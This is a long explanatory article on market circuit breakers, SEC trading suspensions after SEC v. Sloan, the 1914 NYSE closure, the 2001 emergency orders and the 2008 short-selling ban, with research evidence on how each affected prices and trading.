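Halts in single shares happen much more often than market-wide halts, so researchers have more data on them. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) examined 8,896 halts on European trading venues between April and December 2016. Most of the team worked for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU markets regulator, which issues guidelines on such halts. They compared the ten minutes before and after each halt and found that prices were less volatile afterwards, but bid-ask spreads were wider, which made trading more expensive.

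To make this comparison, they had to leave out halts that came within ten minutes of another on the same share. They acknowledge that these are the clearest cases of market stress, so the main result is least informative about the situations in which halts matter most. They also found that when the main exchange stopped trading in a share, trading in it dropped sharply on other venues that were still open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. They call these drops hidden halts.

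Brogaard and Roshak (2016), whose work Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, had a better comparison. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced halts for different groups of American shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares that already had the protection with shares that didn't yet. They found no magnet effect, and extreme price moves became rarer and smaller. Well-informed traders seem to have held back some orders to avoid causing a halt that would stop them from using their information.

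Studies of daily price limits found some magnet effect in Taiwan, India, South Korea and Egypt, but none in Spain or in Japanese index futures. These limits apply to one security at a time, so a trader can usually still sell something else, which isn't possible when the whole market halts.

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001) compared markets that closed for the rest of the session, markets that paused and markets that never stopped. Trading sped up when an interruption was close, as the magnet effect predicts. But prices ended up about as far from their expected values in the markets with halts as in those without. In her review for the Government Office for Science, Ackert concludes that the experiment showed no real harm and no apparent benefit. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because the participants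 were not facing real losses in a national panic, but it suggests that a magnet effect need not distort prices much.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

The best-known example of the magnet effect comes from China. After a severe fall in share prices in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index fell 5 percent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7 percent, the market closed for the day.

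The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and the market closed early. After the 15-minute halt, the index had fallen from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed after a 15-minute halt and only about 15 minutes of trading. The commission suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2 percent the next day.

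The small gap between the thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. When trading resumed with the index 5 percent down, a further fall of about 2.1 percent would close the market until the next day. Investors had been able to consider this during the 15-minute halt. Anyone who needed to sell that day had good reason to sell at once, and each sale brought the closure nearer. In the United States, an index that reopens 7 percent down must fall another 6.5 percent to reach the next threshold, which stops trading for only 15 minutes, and 14 percent from the reopening level to close the market for the day.

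Something similar had happened in New York in October 1997, when the thresholds were about 2.6 percentage points apart. China's regulator set them even closer together, in a market where large daily moves were more common. Chen argues that a volatile market needs a wider threshold than the American one, because a tight threshold interrupts ordinary trading and triggers the magnet effect more often.

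Even so, the Chinese market was already under stress when the circuit breaker rule began, and might have fallen sharply without it. Guillaumie and colleagues call the rush to sell only a potential explanation. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility and speculation. They note that individual investors dominate trading in China, which may limit how far the result applies elsewhere.

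In July 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited the episode in China when it recommended raising the lowest US threshold from 7 percent to about 10. The working group rejected the change after March 2020, and the one person who had served on both bodies agreed that the new data did not support it. The CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment managers, accepted the need for circuit breakers but wanted exchanges to use them only as a last resort, because they can stop prices from adjusting to real news.

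### South Korea in 2026

In 2026 South Korea began to provide a much larger set of market-wide halts to study. A halt begins when the country's main share index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8 percent below the previous close for over a minute. Trading then stops for 20 minutes and resumes with a ten-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A 15 percent fall has the same effect, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day.

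The Korean halt on 29 July was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The fifth came on 26 June, one day after the index had risen 5.42 percent, according to Prokerala's *Seoul bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The last four halts therefore came within five weeks. The United States had only six between 1988 and the end of 2020.

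These halts did not reliably end a fall. Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reported that the index triggered a halt on the morning of 28 July, when it was down about 8 percent, and finished the day down 10.84 percent. It triggered another halt the following day. But unlike the Chinese index, it did not fall quickly to the next threshold after reopening. The next Korean threshold was seven percentage points lower, and reaching it would have stopped trading for only another 20 minutes. This fits the explanation that China's narrow gap between thresholds and early closure encouraged selling, although one day is not much evidence.

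News reports attributed the July falls largely to doubts about spending on AI and, on the 28th, to rising oil prices and worries about US interest rates. If investors were mainly revising their view of what companies were worth, a pause could give them time to settle on a new price, but there was no reason to expect it to restore the old one. The halts were also frequent enough that 8 percent may no longer be a suitable threshold for an index so heavily influenced by a few large chipmakers.

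The Korean halts came at different times of day, which should make it easier for researchers to separate the effect of a halt from the usual calming after the market opens. Some followed a gradual fall, and others came shortly after the opening. *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes one of these early halts, on 8 June. Researchers will still have to estimate what the market would have done if it had stayed open.

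## The SEC's ten-day trading suspension and its limits

The SEC's commissioners can vote to suspend trading in a company's shares if they think the public interest requires it, whereas a market-wide circuit breaker starts automatically. They don't have to warn the company or hear its side first. The law's main safeguard is that the order expires after ten days. For decades the SEC avoided that limit by issuing consecutive orders, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in a case brought by a man who owned 13 shares in one of the suspended companies.

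### What the law allows

Section 12(k)(1)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading in a security if "in its opinion the public interest and the protection of investors so require". This power covers all securities except "exempted" ones, such as US government bonds.

| Part | SEC trading suspension |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and the protection of investors require it |
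| Decision-maker | The SEC's commissioners, by vote |
| Scope | All trading in one security by US brokers and dealers; the company itself keeps operating |
| Time limit | Ten business days |
| Renewal | Only on a new set of circumstances |
| Restart | Immediate for shares on an exchange; elsewhere, brokers must complete new paperwork before they can quote a price |
| Review | A petition to the SEC, which decides whether to hold a hearing, or a challenge in a federal appeals court |

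The SEC can suspend trading on very broad grounds. Its investor bulletin on trading suspensions lists typical reasons, such as missing financial reports, doubts about a press release or signs of price manipulation. But the SEC can also suspend trading when the company has done nothing wrong. In April 2020 it suspended trading in Prestige Capital Corp. because investors might confuse the company with Prestige Ameritech, a large maker of face masks, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *SEC Suspends Trading in 7 OTC Stocks in 4 Days Over COVID Claims*.

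Until 1990 the Act limited a suspension to "ten days", which the SEC counted as calendar days. Congress then changed the limit to ten business days, so a suspension now usually lasts about two weeks.

The SEC gives no warning of a suspension, because a warning could damage an investigation and would hurt the company if the SEC then decided not to suspend trading. Anyone the suspension harms can file a sworn petition under the SEC's Rule 550 (text at FindLaw). The SEC may hold a hearing, ask for written arguments or decide on the facts it has. A court can block the order only after a panel of judges holds a hearing and finds the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A petition or court challenge can shorten the suspension only if it succeeds within the ten business days.

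Under section 12(j), the SEC can also stop trading in a company's shares by suspending their registration for up to 12 months or revoking it, if the company has broken the Act or the SEC's rules. This is slower, because the SEC must first give notice and offer a formal hearing.

### An order from issue to expiry

Nano Magic is a small Michigan company that makes cleaning products. In early 2020 its average closing share price rose 218 percent within weeks, from less than a dollar to more than two, and its trading volume rose 770 percent. Claims were circulating online that the company had a patent on a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus. The *Initial Decision on Equal Access to Justice Act Application* (2025), by the SEC's chief administrative law judge, Dean Metry, describes what followed.

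On 30 April three of the four commissioners voted to suspend trading. The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2020) cited questions about the accuracy of information in the market since at least 24 February, including the patent claim. The suspension ran for ten business days, from 9:30 a.m. on Friday 1 May to 11:59 p.m. on Thursday 14 May.

On 6 May Nano Magic announced that it had never claimed such a patent and believed outsiders had posted the claim on internet message boards. It petitioned the SEC the same day to lift the suspension, and over the next two days asked for a quick decision. The SEC did not rule. On 14 May its enforcement staff disclosed the main facts behind the order, which then expired.

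Investors had a public denial of the patent claim within a week, and the suspension kept anyone from buying the shares because of the rumour in the meantime. But the company had no effective way to contest the order while it was in force.

### Canadian Javelin and the 37 orders

The SEC used to extend suspensions beyond ten days by issuing consecutive orders. On 29 November 1973 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, whose shares traded on the American Stock Exchange and several Canadian exchanges, apparently because of misleading press releases. The SEC issued a new order each time the ten days ran out, and trading did not resume until 26 January 1975, almost 14 months after the first order.

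Three months later, on 29 April 1975, the SEC issued the first of 37 more consecutive suspension orders, after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had started a large investigation into possible manipulation of the share price. The orders ran until 2 May 1976, which is 370 days counting both the first and last dates, or ten calendar days per order. American brokers could therefore trade the shares for only three months in nearly two and a half years.

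Samuel Sloan owned 13 shares of Canadian Javelin and had also bought and sold short a substantial amount of its stock. He challenged the first series of orders in the federal appeals court in New York. In October 1975 the court dismissed most of his claims as frivolous, but took seriously his argument that the SEC could not issue ten-day orders one after another. By then the first series had ended and the second was under way, so the court thought it lacked the facts to decide. It told Sloan to first try the hearing the SEC had offered him.

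Sloan asked for a hearing immediately but didn't get one. On 23 April 1976 he went back to court, and nine days later the second series of suspensions ended. The SEC said it had no plans to suspend the shares again, but the appeals court decided the case anyway, in Sloan's favour. The SEC then took the case to the Supreme Court, where Sloan argued for himself in March 1978. On 15 May, in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine justices agreed that he should win.

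### Why the Court ruled against the SEC

The justices first had to decide whether there was still a case, because no suspension had been in force for almost two years and American courts normally refuse to rule on a dispute that is over. They make an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that the disputed action ends too soon for a court to deal with it fully and the same person can reasonably expect to face it again.

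Sloan's case met both conditions. Even two consecutive orders would then have lasted no more than 20 days, far too short for a lawsuit to be decided. The SEC had also twice suspended Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year, and its staff reports called the company a "chronic violator". Justice William Rehnquist wrote in the Court's opinion that the company had "a history of sailing close to the wind". Without this exception, an agency could escape review of almost any short order by letting it expire.

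On the main question, the SEC argued that ten days was the limit for a single order, and that it could issue another whenever it decided that the public interest still required one. Rehnquist read it as the most time the SEC could stop trading for any one set of circumstances. He gave several reasons beyond the wording itself:

- Stopping trading without notice or a hearing is "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact" on a company and its shareholders. If Congress had meant the SEC to use it indefinitely, it would have said so clearly.
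- Where the Act allows longer measures, as in section 12(j), it requires notice and a chance to be heard. It would be odd for Congress to require a hearing before a 12-month suspension but allow an endless one without it.
- The ten days give the SEC time to prepare its other remedies, such as asking a court for an injunction or starting proceedings under section 12(j). If it could keep renewing the emergency order, it would have little need of them.

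The Court did not rule out a second suspension on new facts, such as the discovery of another, unrelated fraud. The SEC's lawyer tried to justify the second series this way, citing three reasons for it: the suspected manipulation, a change in the company's management and the company's failure to file current reports. Rehnquist doubted that these reasons were independent. He pointed out that even if they were, 34 of the 37 orders had no new reason behind them.

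### The SEC's arguments

The SEC argued that it could surely suspend trading in a share again if it discovered a new fraud 30 days after the first order, and that it would make no sense to forbid this if the discovery came on day ten. Since the Act did not say that a second order needed new evidence, the SEC concluded that it could issue one without any. Rehnquist accepted for the sake of argument that the SEC could issue a second order if it found new evidence, but replied that this did not imply a power to renew a suspension on the same facts.

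The SEC also argued that its other remedies were too weak. It said that an injunction takes time and evidence to obtain and works only against a wrongdoer, whereas sometimes investors just need longer to learn what is going on. Rehnquist was not persuaded, partly because the SEC had sued Canadian Javelin at the same time as it began the first series of orders. He added that if investors lacked information, the SEC could publish its reasons on the tenth day and let them decide for themselves. This is a good answer when the SEC knows what is wrong, but it is less helpful when investigators are still trying to find out.

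The SEC's best argument was probably historical. It had been issuing consecutive orders since 1944, and it told a congressional subcommittee about the practice in 1963. A Senate committee then wrote that it "accepts this interpretation", and Congress re-enacted the power unchanged in 1964. Rehnquist answered that a few sentences in committee papers could not override the plain words of the law, and that the SEC had apparently never explained in any detail why it thought the practice legal. In 1975, another Senate committee had also said it expected the SEC to use section 12(j) for long suspensions.

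Justice Harry Blackmun found the history more persuasive. He agreed that Sloan should win, but thought Congress had accepted some restrained use of consecutive orders in a real emergency, for example when the SEC could not properly inform the public about a suspected manipulation within ten days. He also noted that the alternative, Section 12(j), does not help if the lawbreaker is someone other than the company, if the shares are not registered, or while a hearing is pending. In this case, however, the SEC had given shareholders almost no explanation for more than a year, and Blackmun thought that went well beyond what Congress had intended.

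Justice William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had been too gentle with the SEC. The majority opinion did not mention that the SEC had suspended trading in one security for 13 years. That figure came from a brief by Canadian Javelin, which had an interest in the case. Using only ten-day orders, the SEC would have needed about 475 of them. Brennan conceded that this example was extreme, but said the record was full of suspensions that lasted most of a year.

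Brennan was also troubled by the SEC's secrecy. All but one of its public notices in the Canadian Javelin case used the same stock sentence, stating only that the public interest required a suspension. When the SEC finally agreed to a hearing, it told Sloan to explain under oath why its conclusions were wrong, without telling him what they were. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot".

He feared that the ruling would "have no force" unless the SEC gave reasons for each order. If a second suspension is legal only on new facts, somebody outside the SEC has to be able to see those facts. The SEC's notices seem to have improved since then, judging by the Nano Magic order, which named the patent claim. But the SEC later refused to release even a redacted copy of the staff memo behind that order.

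Congress has not reversed the decision. When it rewrote section 12(k) in 1990, it lengthened the limit to ten business days but added no power to renew. The same section now lets the SEC extend some emergency orders for the wider market to a total of up to 30 days if it finds that the emergency continues. So where Congress wanted to allow renewal, it wrote the conditions into the law.

### What happens after the tenth day

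Under the SEC's rules, shares that trade on an exchange can resume trading as soon as the suspension ends. But many of the stocks the SEC suspends trade over the counter (OTC), through dealers who publish the prices at which they are willing to buy and sell. Trading in these stocks doesn't automatically return to normal when the suspension ends.

After a suspension ends, rule 15c2-11 can delay the return of brokers' quotes. This anti-fraud rule normally requires a broker to check current information about a company before quoting a price for its shares. Under the "piggyback exception", brokers can skip the check if other brokers are already quoting the share regularly, but a suspension can end that exception. To restart quotes, a broker must then review the company's accounts and other details and file Form 211 with FINRA, which oversees brokers. Usually, quotes can resume only after FINRA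 has processed the form.

No broker has to file one, and few have much reason to. Securities Lawyer 101, a blog run by the law firm Hamilton & Associates, notes that a broker who files takes on legal liability and must state on the form whether the SEC has ever suspended the shares. The fees from trading a small company's shares are unlikely to be worth the risk. Until a broker files, investors can trade the shares only on the grey market, where no prices are published. Brokers may carry out orders that customers bring to them, but may not recommend the shares. The SEC warns that if no market exists, the shares may be worthless.

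Nano Magic needed nearly three years to find a broker who would file the form. The SEC's *Order Requesting Additional Briefs* (2024) lists restoring the piggyback exception among the company's requests. Nano Magic described its position as "an unending form of trading and regulatory purgatory". The SEC's enforcement staff replied in 2021 that the company had not shown what it had done to get its shares quoted again. That criticism may have been fair, but a company can't file the form itself and has to persuade a reluctant broker to do it.

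This largely defeats the purpose of a time limit, because people who want the suspension to end can't just wait for it to expire. They have to find somebody willing to act, and the suspension has made that harder. The paperwork does protect investors from buying shares in a company that nobody has checked, a real danger in this market. But the law treats the suspension as a ten-day emergency measure and requires very little of the SEC before it imposes one.

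### What happens to the price

The SEC acknowledges that a suspension often causes a dramatic fall in the share price. It gives no average figure, and a reliable one would be hard to produce. The price may fall because the SEC has revealed a problem, or because the suspension interrupted a scheme that had pushed the price up. In either case, the suspension would have worked, since a share that has doubled on a false rumour ought to fall. But the price may also fall because the shares have become hard to sell, or because investors assume that any company the SEC suspends must be a fraud, and these effects would hurt an honest company too.

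To tell the causes apart, a researcher would need to compare suspended shares with similar ones that had attracted the same suspicions but kept trading. In over-the-counter markets, the worst-hit shares may also have no published price after the suspension, so a study that used only shares with a price would understate the losses.

### How the SEC has used the power since 2012

The SEC's largest use of suspensions was against shell companies, which have shares but little or no business, and it had little to do with sudden emergencies. Fraudsters can take over a dormant shell, sometimes through sham court proceedings, and use it to sell worthless shares to the public. On 14 May 2012 the SEC suspended 379 OTC shares as part of a campaign called Operation Shell Expel. In June 2013 it suspended 61 more, then the second-largest number at once, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Issues Trading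 Suspensions of 61 Companies* (2013).

The SEC probably suspended such companies mainly for the lasting effect. A dormant shell usually has no recent accounts for a broker to check, so a ten-day order could permanently stop brokers from quoting its shares. That seems a sensible way to deal with hundreds of abandoned companies, but it differs from the purpose Rehnquist described, which was to give the SEC time to prepare a remedy. In 2012 the SEC appears to have used the suspension itself as the remedy, without the hearing that section 12(j) would have required.

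The pandemic orders of 2020 fit the emergency purpose better. In the pandemic's early months, the SEC suspended trading in more than 20 companies over information about their work on the coronavirus. One had claimed to be making products that prevented COVID-19, and another had claimed it could supply testing equipment. The SEC's chairman counted about three dozen suspensions of all kinds in the 2020 financial year, according to the National Law Review.

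In September 2025 the SEC began a new series of suspensions, this time of companies listed on the big exchanges. By late February 2026 it had suspended 14 companies based in Asia, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). The SEC suspected pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a share and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. One of the first two companies suspended was QMMM Holdings, a digital marketing company whose shares had risen nearly 1,000 percent in less than three weeks. Newsroom America lists later orders, including one for Happy City Holdings in June 2026 and one for TJGC Group in October.

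These shares should have been able to trade again after ten business days, because rule 15c2-11 mainly affects OTC shares. But the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq then halted nearly all of them indefinitely. Tejal Shah, a former senior official in the SEC's New York office, told Bloomberg Government that the timing suggested coordination between the exchanges and the SEC. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment.

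The *Sloan* ruling limits what the SEC can do under section 12(k), but exchanges halt shares under their own rules, so they can keep a share from trading long after an SEC suspension would have to end. This may be justified, because in many of these cases the people promoting the shares were unknown and may have had no connection to the company. That is close to the gap Blackmun identified in section 12(j), which the SEC can't use if the company has done nothing wrong. The promoters may then start again when trading resumes. Still, like Canadian Javelin's shareholders, the shareholders in these companies don't know when they will be able to sell. Pitanium, a Hong Kong cosmetics company, said it had given Nasdaq's reviewer the information requested so far, but it was still waiting.

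In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to use suspensions for a different purpose, imposing one for ten business days whenever the government adds a Chinese company to one of its national security lists. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that a temporary suspension can become a "practical death sentence for a stock". For companies this large, that would depend mostly on whether the exchanges added their own halts. The proposal would also change what triggers a suspension. Investors may already know what Alibaba does, and its place on a government list would be public, so ten days without trading would do little to inform them. Section 12(k) is worded loosely enough that the SEC might be able to justify the suspension anyway.

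### Getting an order lifted

There seems to be no official count of suspension orders that the SEC has lifted early. Securities Lawyer 101 tells shareholders not to expect a quick resolution and says that most of the time there is none. Nano Magic eventually won its petition, but its experience shows why winning may do little good.

Both sides had finished their written arguments by 28 May 2020, two weeks after the suspension ended. The SEC then did nothing for more than a year. In August 2021 it said the petition raised significant issues and asked whether the company was still suffering any harm. In February 2022 Nano Magic asked a federal appeals court to order the SEC to decide. The court refused that June, partly because the SEC said it expected to rule in the coming months, but the SEC took another 27 months to do so.

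Meanwhile the SEC disclosed more of the information it had relied on. It said that Ronald Berman, a Nano Magic director, had sold shares at a profit during the suspicious promotion. The company replied that the seller was his brother Robert, who was not a director. The enforcement staff said this made no difference, because false information in the market was enough to justify the suspension, whoever had spread it. They may have been right about the law, but a company could correct this kind of mistake in a day if the SEC showed it the evidence.

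On 10 October 2024, four years and five months after Nano Magic filed its petition, the SEC granted it and cancelled the suspension as of the day it was issued. The SEC gave no reasons, and brokers were already quoting the shares again by then. The company asked the SEC to pay its legal costs. Metry denied the request in July 2025 because the law on costs covers only proceedings that require a formal hearing, although he thought the company's arguments had considerable merit. The commissioners agreed that September to review his decision, in the SEC's *Order Granting Petition for Review and Scheduling Briefs* (2025).

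The SEC has since rejected another company's petition over a pandemic suspension, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the result, but wrote that companies can challenge a suspension directly in a federal appeals court without petitioning the SEC first. This would spare them years of waiting for the agency to review its own order. A court would still be unlikely to rule within ten business days, so a company would usually have to show either that it could reasonably expect another suspension, which is the exception Sloan relied on, or that the first one was still causing harm.

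## Orders that closed or restricted the whole US market

On 31 July 1914, as war spread across Europe, the New York Stock Exchange closed "until further notice", and no shares traded there for over four months. The closure affected almost everyone who owned American shares or lent money against them, whereas an SEC suspension stops trading in one security. No law governed the closure, and it had no end date. Congress later gave the SEC powers to close or restrict the whole market for limited periods. The SEC tested those limits most seriously in 2008, when it banned short selling in about 800 financial companies.

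### The closure of 1914

By that Friday morning, the London exchange and most others in Europe had closed. Foreigners who wanted cash for the war could still sell their American securities in New York and take the proceeds home in gold. The New York exchange's average of 50 shares had fallen 8 percent the day before, and brokers reported a flood of orders to sell at any price.

*The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* (1915), by the exchange's president, Noble, describes the morning of the closure. The governing committee met at 9:45, with 36 of its 42 members present. A large majority voted to close, and the committee adjourned four minutes before trading was due to start. The exchange was a private association and needed nobody's permission. The head of the banks' clearing house had said that he and some colleagues agreed with closing, but another leading banker sent word that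 it would be a grave mistake.

Noble insisted that no outsider had pushed the exchange into closing. But *Birth of the Federal Reserve* (Silber, 2003) cites the autobiography of Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who recalled sending the governors a message at 9:30 suggesting that they close. Both men had reasons to claim the decision, since Noble was arguing against government control of the exchange and McAdoo was writing about his own career. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Wall Street Closed Its Doors for Four Months* (2023) credits McAdoo with closing the exchange, which seems too strong, because the governors voted and some voted no.

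Noble also argued that only a private body could have acted in time. He said officials would have needed persuading, and if the exchange had been a corporation, an opponent might have obtained a court order keeping it open until the damage was done. This is a good reason to let somebody stop trading quickly, but it isn't a reason to let the same people decide how long the stop lasts.

Three days later the governors gave a committee of five full authority over the exchange's business until it reopened. The committee told members to trade only when absolutely necessary, and to do so quietly. It persuaded auctioneers to stop selling securities, and it persuaded newspapers not to publish alarming prices. Even so, a street market soon grew up on nearby New Street. Silber found that prices there in the last days of August were almost the same as when the exchange closed, and in September they were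 only about 2.5 percent lower. European investors could not easily sell on New Street, so these prices are imperfect evidence of what would have happened if the exchange had reopened. Still, they suggest that the danger of a collapse had largely passed within a month.

Silber argues that McAdoo used his influence to keep the exchange shut for the remaining months because he wanted to keep gold in the country. The new Federal Reserve needed gold to back its banknotes, and its regional banks did not open until 16 November. If Silber is right, a closure that began as a response to panic continued for a different purpose, and nobody had to defend the change in public. A time limit would at least have forced the exchange to decide again whether to stay closed, and perhaps to give its reasons.

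The restart was gradual. About $100 million of trades from 30 July were still unsettled when the exchange closed, and by 22 September its members had settled nearly all of them, apart from those of a few insolvent firms. Bond trading resumed on 28 November. Restricted share trading followed on 12 December according to Silber, or 15 December according to the Saturday Evening Post.

### The powers Congress gave the SEC

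Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act now gives the SEC two powers over the whole market, each with different limits. The SEC can suspend all trading, or it can issue an emergency order that changes the rules while trading continues.

| Part | Suspension of all trading | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and the protection of investors require it | An emergency, such as sudden and excessive price swings or a major disruption of trading or settlement |
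| Decision-maker | The SEC, once the President has replied that he does not disapprove | The SEC alone |
| Scope | All trading in securities, except exempted ones | Almost any rule or activity that the SEC or an exchange regulates |
| Time limit | 90 calendar days | Ten business days |
| Renewal | The law mentions none | Up to 30 calendar days in total, if the SEC finds that the emergency still exists and the order is still necessary |
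| Restart | The law sets no procedure | The normal rules apply again |
| Review | The President can end it; a federal appeals court can review it | The same |

The SEC cannot suspend all trading until it has notified the President and received an answer. It must also consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC first, unless the emergency makes that impracticable.

Congress placed the SEC's power to close the market in section 12(k) in 1975 and required the President's approval to use it. In 1990, after the 1987 crash, Congress replaced that requirement with the present rule and added the power to issue emergency orders, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes. At first, an emergency order could last no more than ten business days, including extensions.

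### The first emergency orders, September 2001

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 closed the US stock markets until Monday 17 September, their longest closure since the First World War. The SEC then used its emergency powers for the first time, to help the markets reopen. Its orders of 14 September relaxed several rules, as the SEC announced that day:

- Companies could buy back their own shares without the usual limits on volume and timing.
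- Brokerage firms could ignore the days of closure when calculating whether they had enough capital.
- Mutual funds could borrow from related companies, and their boards no longer had to meet in person.
- Accountants could help clients near the World Trade Center recover their records without breaking the rules on auditors' independence.

The share buybacks mattered most because they could bring buyers into a market where many people might want to sell. The SEC's *Order Extending Emergency Order* (2001) continued the emergency relief for five more business days, from 24 to 28 September, which used up the ten days the law allowed.

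On the 28th the SEC granted further relief on buybacks until 12 October under section 36, its general power to exempt people from securities rules. It said this was "not an extension of the emergency orders", although the practical effect was similar for a company buying its own shares. Buyback relief ended on that date, four weeks after it first began, and the SEC's *Easing of Issuer Repurchase Restrictions to End; Will Not Be Renewed* (2001) gave notice the day before.

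Here the SEC used section 36, a separate power that Congress had given it, to relax a restriction. An exemption under that section lets companies do something the rules would otherwise forbid, so the SEC could not have used one to keep shareholders from selling. The action still slightly resembles the consecutive suspensions that the Supreme Court rejected in *SEC v. Sloan*, because the SEC again went past a ten-day limit without new facts.

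The House Committee on Financial Services thought the SEC had acted entirely within its authority. But to give the SEC more flexibility, the committee supported extending emergency orders to 30 business days, or 90 calendar days if the emergency continued, in its report on the *Emergency Securities Response Act of 2001* (2001). It considered about three months a reasonable limit on the agency's discretion. The bill also widened the definition of an emergency. The attacks had disrupted transport and communications, and the committee wanted the SEC to be able to respond to such problems even if share prices and settlement were not in danger.

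Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2004 as part of a law on intelligence and terrorism. It kept the wider definition but rejected the longer periods, leaving the first limit at ten business days and setting the maximum at 30 calendar days. That maximum applied to a much more controversial order four years later.

### The short-selling orders of 2008

In 2008 banks' share prices were falling sharply, and the SEC worried that short sellers were making the falls worse. Its first order, which took effect on 21 July, covered only 19 financial firms, including the big mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Anyone who wanted to sell these firms' shares short had to arrange to borrow the shares first. This stopped "naked" short selling, in which the seller has not borrowed the shares and may fail to deliver them, but allowed ordinary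 short selling to continue.

The SEC's emergency short sale order was due to end on 29 July 2008. The SEC extended it to 12 August and promised not to extend it again, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Extends Emergency Short Sale Order and Announces Intentions for Future Rulemaking* (2008). It kept that promise, although the law would have allowed another week.

Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. Three days later Britain banned short selling in 32 financial companies, and that evening the SEC banned nearly all short selling in American ones. The SEC announced that its ban covered 799 companies, though the order listed 797. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets" and would not be needed in a market that was working well.

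The SEC's reasoning resembled the case for stopping a bank run. Financial companies depend on other firms' willingness to lend to them and trade with them. If short selling pushed a sound bank's share price below its real value, lenders might lose confidence and withdraw, which could ruin the bank. This could happen, but in September 2008 it was hard to tell which share prices were too low. Short sellers may have been among the first to see that some of these companies were in serious trouble.

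*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) describes how quickly the rules changed. The SEC exempted market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, because they often have to sell shares they don't yet own. The New York Stock Exchange made no such exception when it banned short selling in September 1931, and buyers took advantage of the shortage of sellers to push prices up. On 21 September 2008 the SEC let the exchanges decide which companies to cover. The New York exchange added 32 on the 22nd and 44 the next day. Many were financial companies the SEC had overlooked, but the exchange also added General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance businesses. Eight companies asked to leave the list. The ban eventually covered nearly 1,000 stocks.

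The first ten business days ended on 2 October, and the SEC said it would extend the ban to give Congress time to finish a bailout for the banks. The ban would now end three business days after the bailout became law, or on 17 October if that came sooner. President George W. Bush signed the law on 3 October, so the ban ended at 11:59 p.m. on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

Some of the other emergency measures lasted longer. The SEC planned to turn two of them into interim rules and invited public comments on them. One required large investors to report their short sales, and the other penalised sellers who failed to deliver shares on time. This is close to the purpose the Supreme Court described in *Sloan*, where a short emergency power gives the agency time to prepare a more lasting measure.

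### What the ban did to prices and trading costs

Boehmer and colleagues paired 727 banned stocks with 727 that were never banned, matching them by exchange, company size, trading volume and whether investors could trade options on the shares. They then compared how trading in the two groups changed between August and October 2008.

The ban stopped most short selling, which fell by about 77 percent in the largest companies. But trading conditions became much worse for all except the smallest quarter of the companies the ban covered. Bid-ask spreads widened, individual orders moved prices further, and prices were more volatile during the day.

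The results suggest that short sellers were useful because they competed with dealers to sell shares. Economists had good reason to expect that banning them would instead narrow spreads. Short sellers tend to be well informed, and dealers usually lose money when they trade with somebody better informed, so in theory a ban should let dealers offer better prices.

It is harder to tell what the ban did to share prices, because news of the bailout arrived at the same time and could also have raised bank shares. Boehmer and colleagues therefore looked separately at the companies that joined the list later. Their shares got no lift from the ban and did worse than comparable shares for as long as it lasted. This is useful evidence, but the sample included only 62 of these companies. The exchanges may also have added some of them because investors were already worried about them, so their shares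 might have done badly anyway.

Evidence from other countries is similar. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared shares in 30 countries, using differences in when regulators banned short selling, which shares they covered and how strict the bans were. They found that bans made shares harder to trade and slowed the rate at which prices absorbed news, especially in falling markets. An earlier version, from 2009, also reported that bans failed to support prices, except possibly in the United States. Boehmer and colleagues' results make that exception less convincing, since the bailout could explain the rise in American prices.

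Beber and Pagano found that the bans hurt trading in small companies' shares most, while Boehmer and colleagues found little effect on the smallest American companies. Different data may partly explain the disagreement. Beber and Pagano had only the quoted spread at the end of each day and could not measure how much short selling took place. Boehmer and colleagues had detailed trading records, but only from one country with a fairly short ban. Their evidence is probably the better guide to what the SEC's order did.

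### Whether the time limits worked

The 2008 ban ended as promised, nine days before the latest date the SEC had set. The limit mattered because the banks' troubles were far from over in October, and the SEC could easily have found reasons to extend the ban. Britain's ban, without the same limit, was due to run until 16 January 2009. Tying the end to the bailout law also gave investors a clear idea of when normal trading would return before they knew the exact date.

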